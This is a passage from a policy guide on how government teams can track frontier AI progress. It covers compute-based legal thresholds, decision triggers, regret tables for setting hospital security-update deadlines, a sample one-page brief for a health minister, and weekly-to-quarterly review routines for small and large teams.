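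Other triggers depend on data that companies control. Anthropic said publicly that it was below its own acceleration threshold, but didn't disclose that its private estimate was only just below that threshold. An office can reduce the risk of missing such details by pairing the company's figure with an outside measurement, and by treating a late or missing report as a reason for review. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) also recommends basing triggers partly on measures from outside the companies. It recommends that organisations publish their reasoning for how they would respond to a signal, because each prepares too little when it can't tell what the others will do.

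Legal thresholds based on compute can cover too many ordinary models and still miss dangerous ones. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* traces the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to a 2023 US executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule written for a handful of models may soon cover many ordinary ones. Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which gives it much of the same ability for far less compute, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

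The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, and a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies. California's law requires only an annual review of its definition. The Center for Data Innovation wants CAISI to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would fit the purpose better, but it depends on tests, which also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Regulators could still use compute to decide which models to examine, provided they can also examine capable models below the threshold.

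### Acting too early and acting too late

A trigger only starts a review. Decision-makers still have to weigh the harm of acting before the danger is real against the harm of waiting until it is.

| Decision | Cost of acting too early | Cost of acting too late | Choice that holds up at any pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly hospitals install security updates | Staff time, and faulty updates that shut down systems | Attackers exploit flaws that suppliers have already fixed | A moderately shorter deadline, with testing and a way to reverse updates |
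| When to prepare for job losses | Unused retraining places | People lose their jobs years before help is ready | Build the benefit system now, and expand payments when jobs disappear |
| Whether to license new frontier models | Costs that favour large companies, and delays to useful defensive tools | A dangerous model reaches the public before anyone can stop it | Fund government evaluators and give them access; draft licensing rules, but hold them in reserve |

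If progress slows, the benefit system will still help in an ordinary recession, and the evaluators will find faults in the models that hospitals buy. If it continues at its present pace, both will be ready when the government needs them. Retraining will be less useful if progress accelerates, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time, as RAND warns.

The ministry can compare costs directly for the hospitals' deadline. Each figure below is an invented yearly cost of failed updates and successful attacks, in millions of dollars.

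| Deadline | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| 14 days | 14 | 22 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 days | 30 | 32 | 40 | 20 |

Regret is the difference between an option's cost and that of the cheapest option in the same column. A 14-day deadline is cheapest in only one column, but its regret never exceeds $10 million. The ministry can adopt it without agreeing on how fast AI will progress.

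Critics object that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution, since someone can always imagine a worse disaster. The objection is reasonable, and RAND accepts it. For example, if an adviser raises the loss assigned to the 14-day deadline under acceleration from 50 to 80, that deadline's largest regret rises to 40, and the three-day deadline becomes the preferred choice.

Decision-makers can respond by making the adviser defend both the cost and the probability. With the original figures, moving from 14 days to three saves $10 million if progress accelerates and loses $10 million if it continues. The shorter deadline is worthwhile only if acceleration is more likely than not, and the chance must be higher still if progress might slow. With the adviser's figure of 80, a 20% chance of acceleration would be enough, so the decision depends on the evidence for that figure. The table should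 also include the costs of precaution, even those that are hard to see, such as research that nobody starts because of a new rule.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because even a very unlikely loss can outweigh any cost if it is imagined to be large enough. In such cases, a government can write a plan without paying for everything in it. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that policymakers often foresaw the forces behind recent crises but failed to plan for their most difficult forms. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) used exercises about the arrival of advanced AI to develop playbooks for the US government, along with capabilities such as early warning of biological threats. An exercise costs far less than a national programme and may show that part of the programme is unnecessary.

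There are other ways to act early with little downside. On 15 April 2026, the month of the Claude Mythos Preview result, two British ministers warned business leaders that AI models could find and exploit software flaws, work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats*). If the danger had turned out to be smaller, the letter would have led businesses to do little more than improve their security.

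### A one-page brief for December 2026

The US and UK standards largely agree on what a brief should contain. ODNI wants briefs to state the main message first, include significant contrary evidence, and explain what has changed since the last assessment. PHIA's common analytical standards (2025) call for judgements that events could prove wrong, each with a probability and a timeframe. They also require analysts to keep a fully referenced version, which the minister need not read.

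ODNI expects recurring briefs to note any change in their judgements, but doesn't require them to confirm that the rest still hold. A monthly AI brief should confirm the important judgements that haven't changed, because a minister who sees only new results may think that everything is changing. This example is for the health minister and gives probabilities on the UK scale.

> **AI and hospital security: 5 December 2026**
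>
> Hospitals should install security updates within 14 days instead of 30. The best AI models can now break into a well-defended simulated network, and criminals may be able to download similar models within months.
>
> | Status | Judgement | Probability | Confidence |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Changed | At least two closed models can break into such a network unaided | Almost certain (95% or more) | High: AISI tested both, and they succeeded in every completed run |
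> | Changed | Anthropic's models are improving faster than they did before October 2025 | Highly likely (80–90%) | Moderate: METR saw internal data that is not public |
> | Changed | AI has found a serious weakness in cryptography that hospitals use | Likely (55–75%) | Low: the companies have not named the algorithms |
> | Unchanged | At the end of March 2027, the best open-weight models will still be at least three months behind closed ones on cyber tasks | Highly likely (80–90%) | Moderate: three organisations broadly agree, but the latest reading is from October |
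> | Unchanged | No model will meet Epoch AI's standard for staff on half of its test tasks by 30 June 2027 | Likely (55–75%) | Low: the tasks come from one small organisation, and scores are rising fast |
>
> The strongest contrary evidence is that AISI tested the models in a simulation with their safeguards switched off, so the models' success rate against real hospitals is unknown. Faster updates can also cause failures. US officials linked an NSA outage in November to repairs of newly found flaws.
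>
> The ministry should consider a shorter deadline if an open-weight model beats AISI's hardest network, or if two sources estimate that open-weight models are less than three months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. It should return to 30 days if faulty updates disrupt more hospitals than attacks do over a three-month period.

### A routine for two people or twenty

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends reviewing policies every three or six months. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six, so quarterly reviews are safer for hospital security.

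Some evidence can't wait for a quarterly review. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion piece by the head of CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials. The council would send its assessment to one senior White House official with the authority to order tests or start an emergency response. A single ministry can hold weekly reviews and name an official to act on them without setting up a council.

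| | Team of two | Team of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Read new company documents and evaluators' results, grade the main claims, and check every trigger | Do the same by subject, and send half a page to the official who owns the triggers |
| Monthly | Write the one-page brief and update the forecast log | Also have someone who did not write the brief argue against it, and test new models on the ministry's own tasks |
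| Quarterly | Update the indicator cards, score finished forecasts, renew or replace triggers, and send companies the standard questions | Also rehearse one trigger with the people who would respond, and compare notes with other governments' evaluators |

Two people have about 40 working days a month between them. If each spends a day and a half a week on reading and the brief takes four days, 24 days remain for ministers' questions and the quarterly work. They should follow perhaps five indicators and rely on AISI, METR and Epoch AI for measurements. At least one of them needs to understand test setups well enough to tell when two scores can't be compared.

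A team of twenty could have a head, six people who test models, four who study company documents and seek unpublished evidence, four who know how hospitals and other services work, three forecasters and two editors. The main advantage of such a team is that it can produce its own evidence. Specialists may add indicators faster than anyone removes them, which is the main risk, so the head should review the indicators each quarter and drop any that haven't affected a decision.
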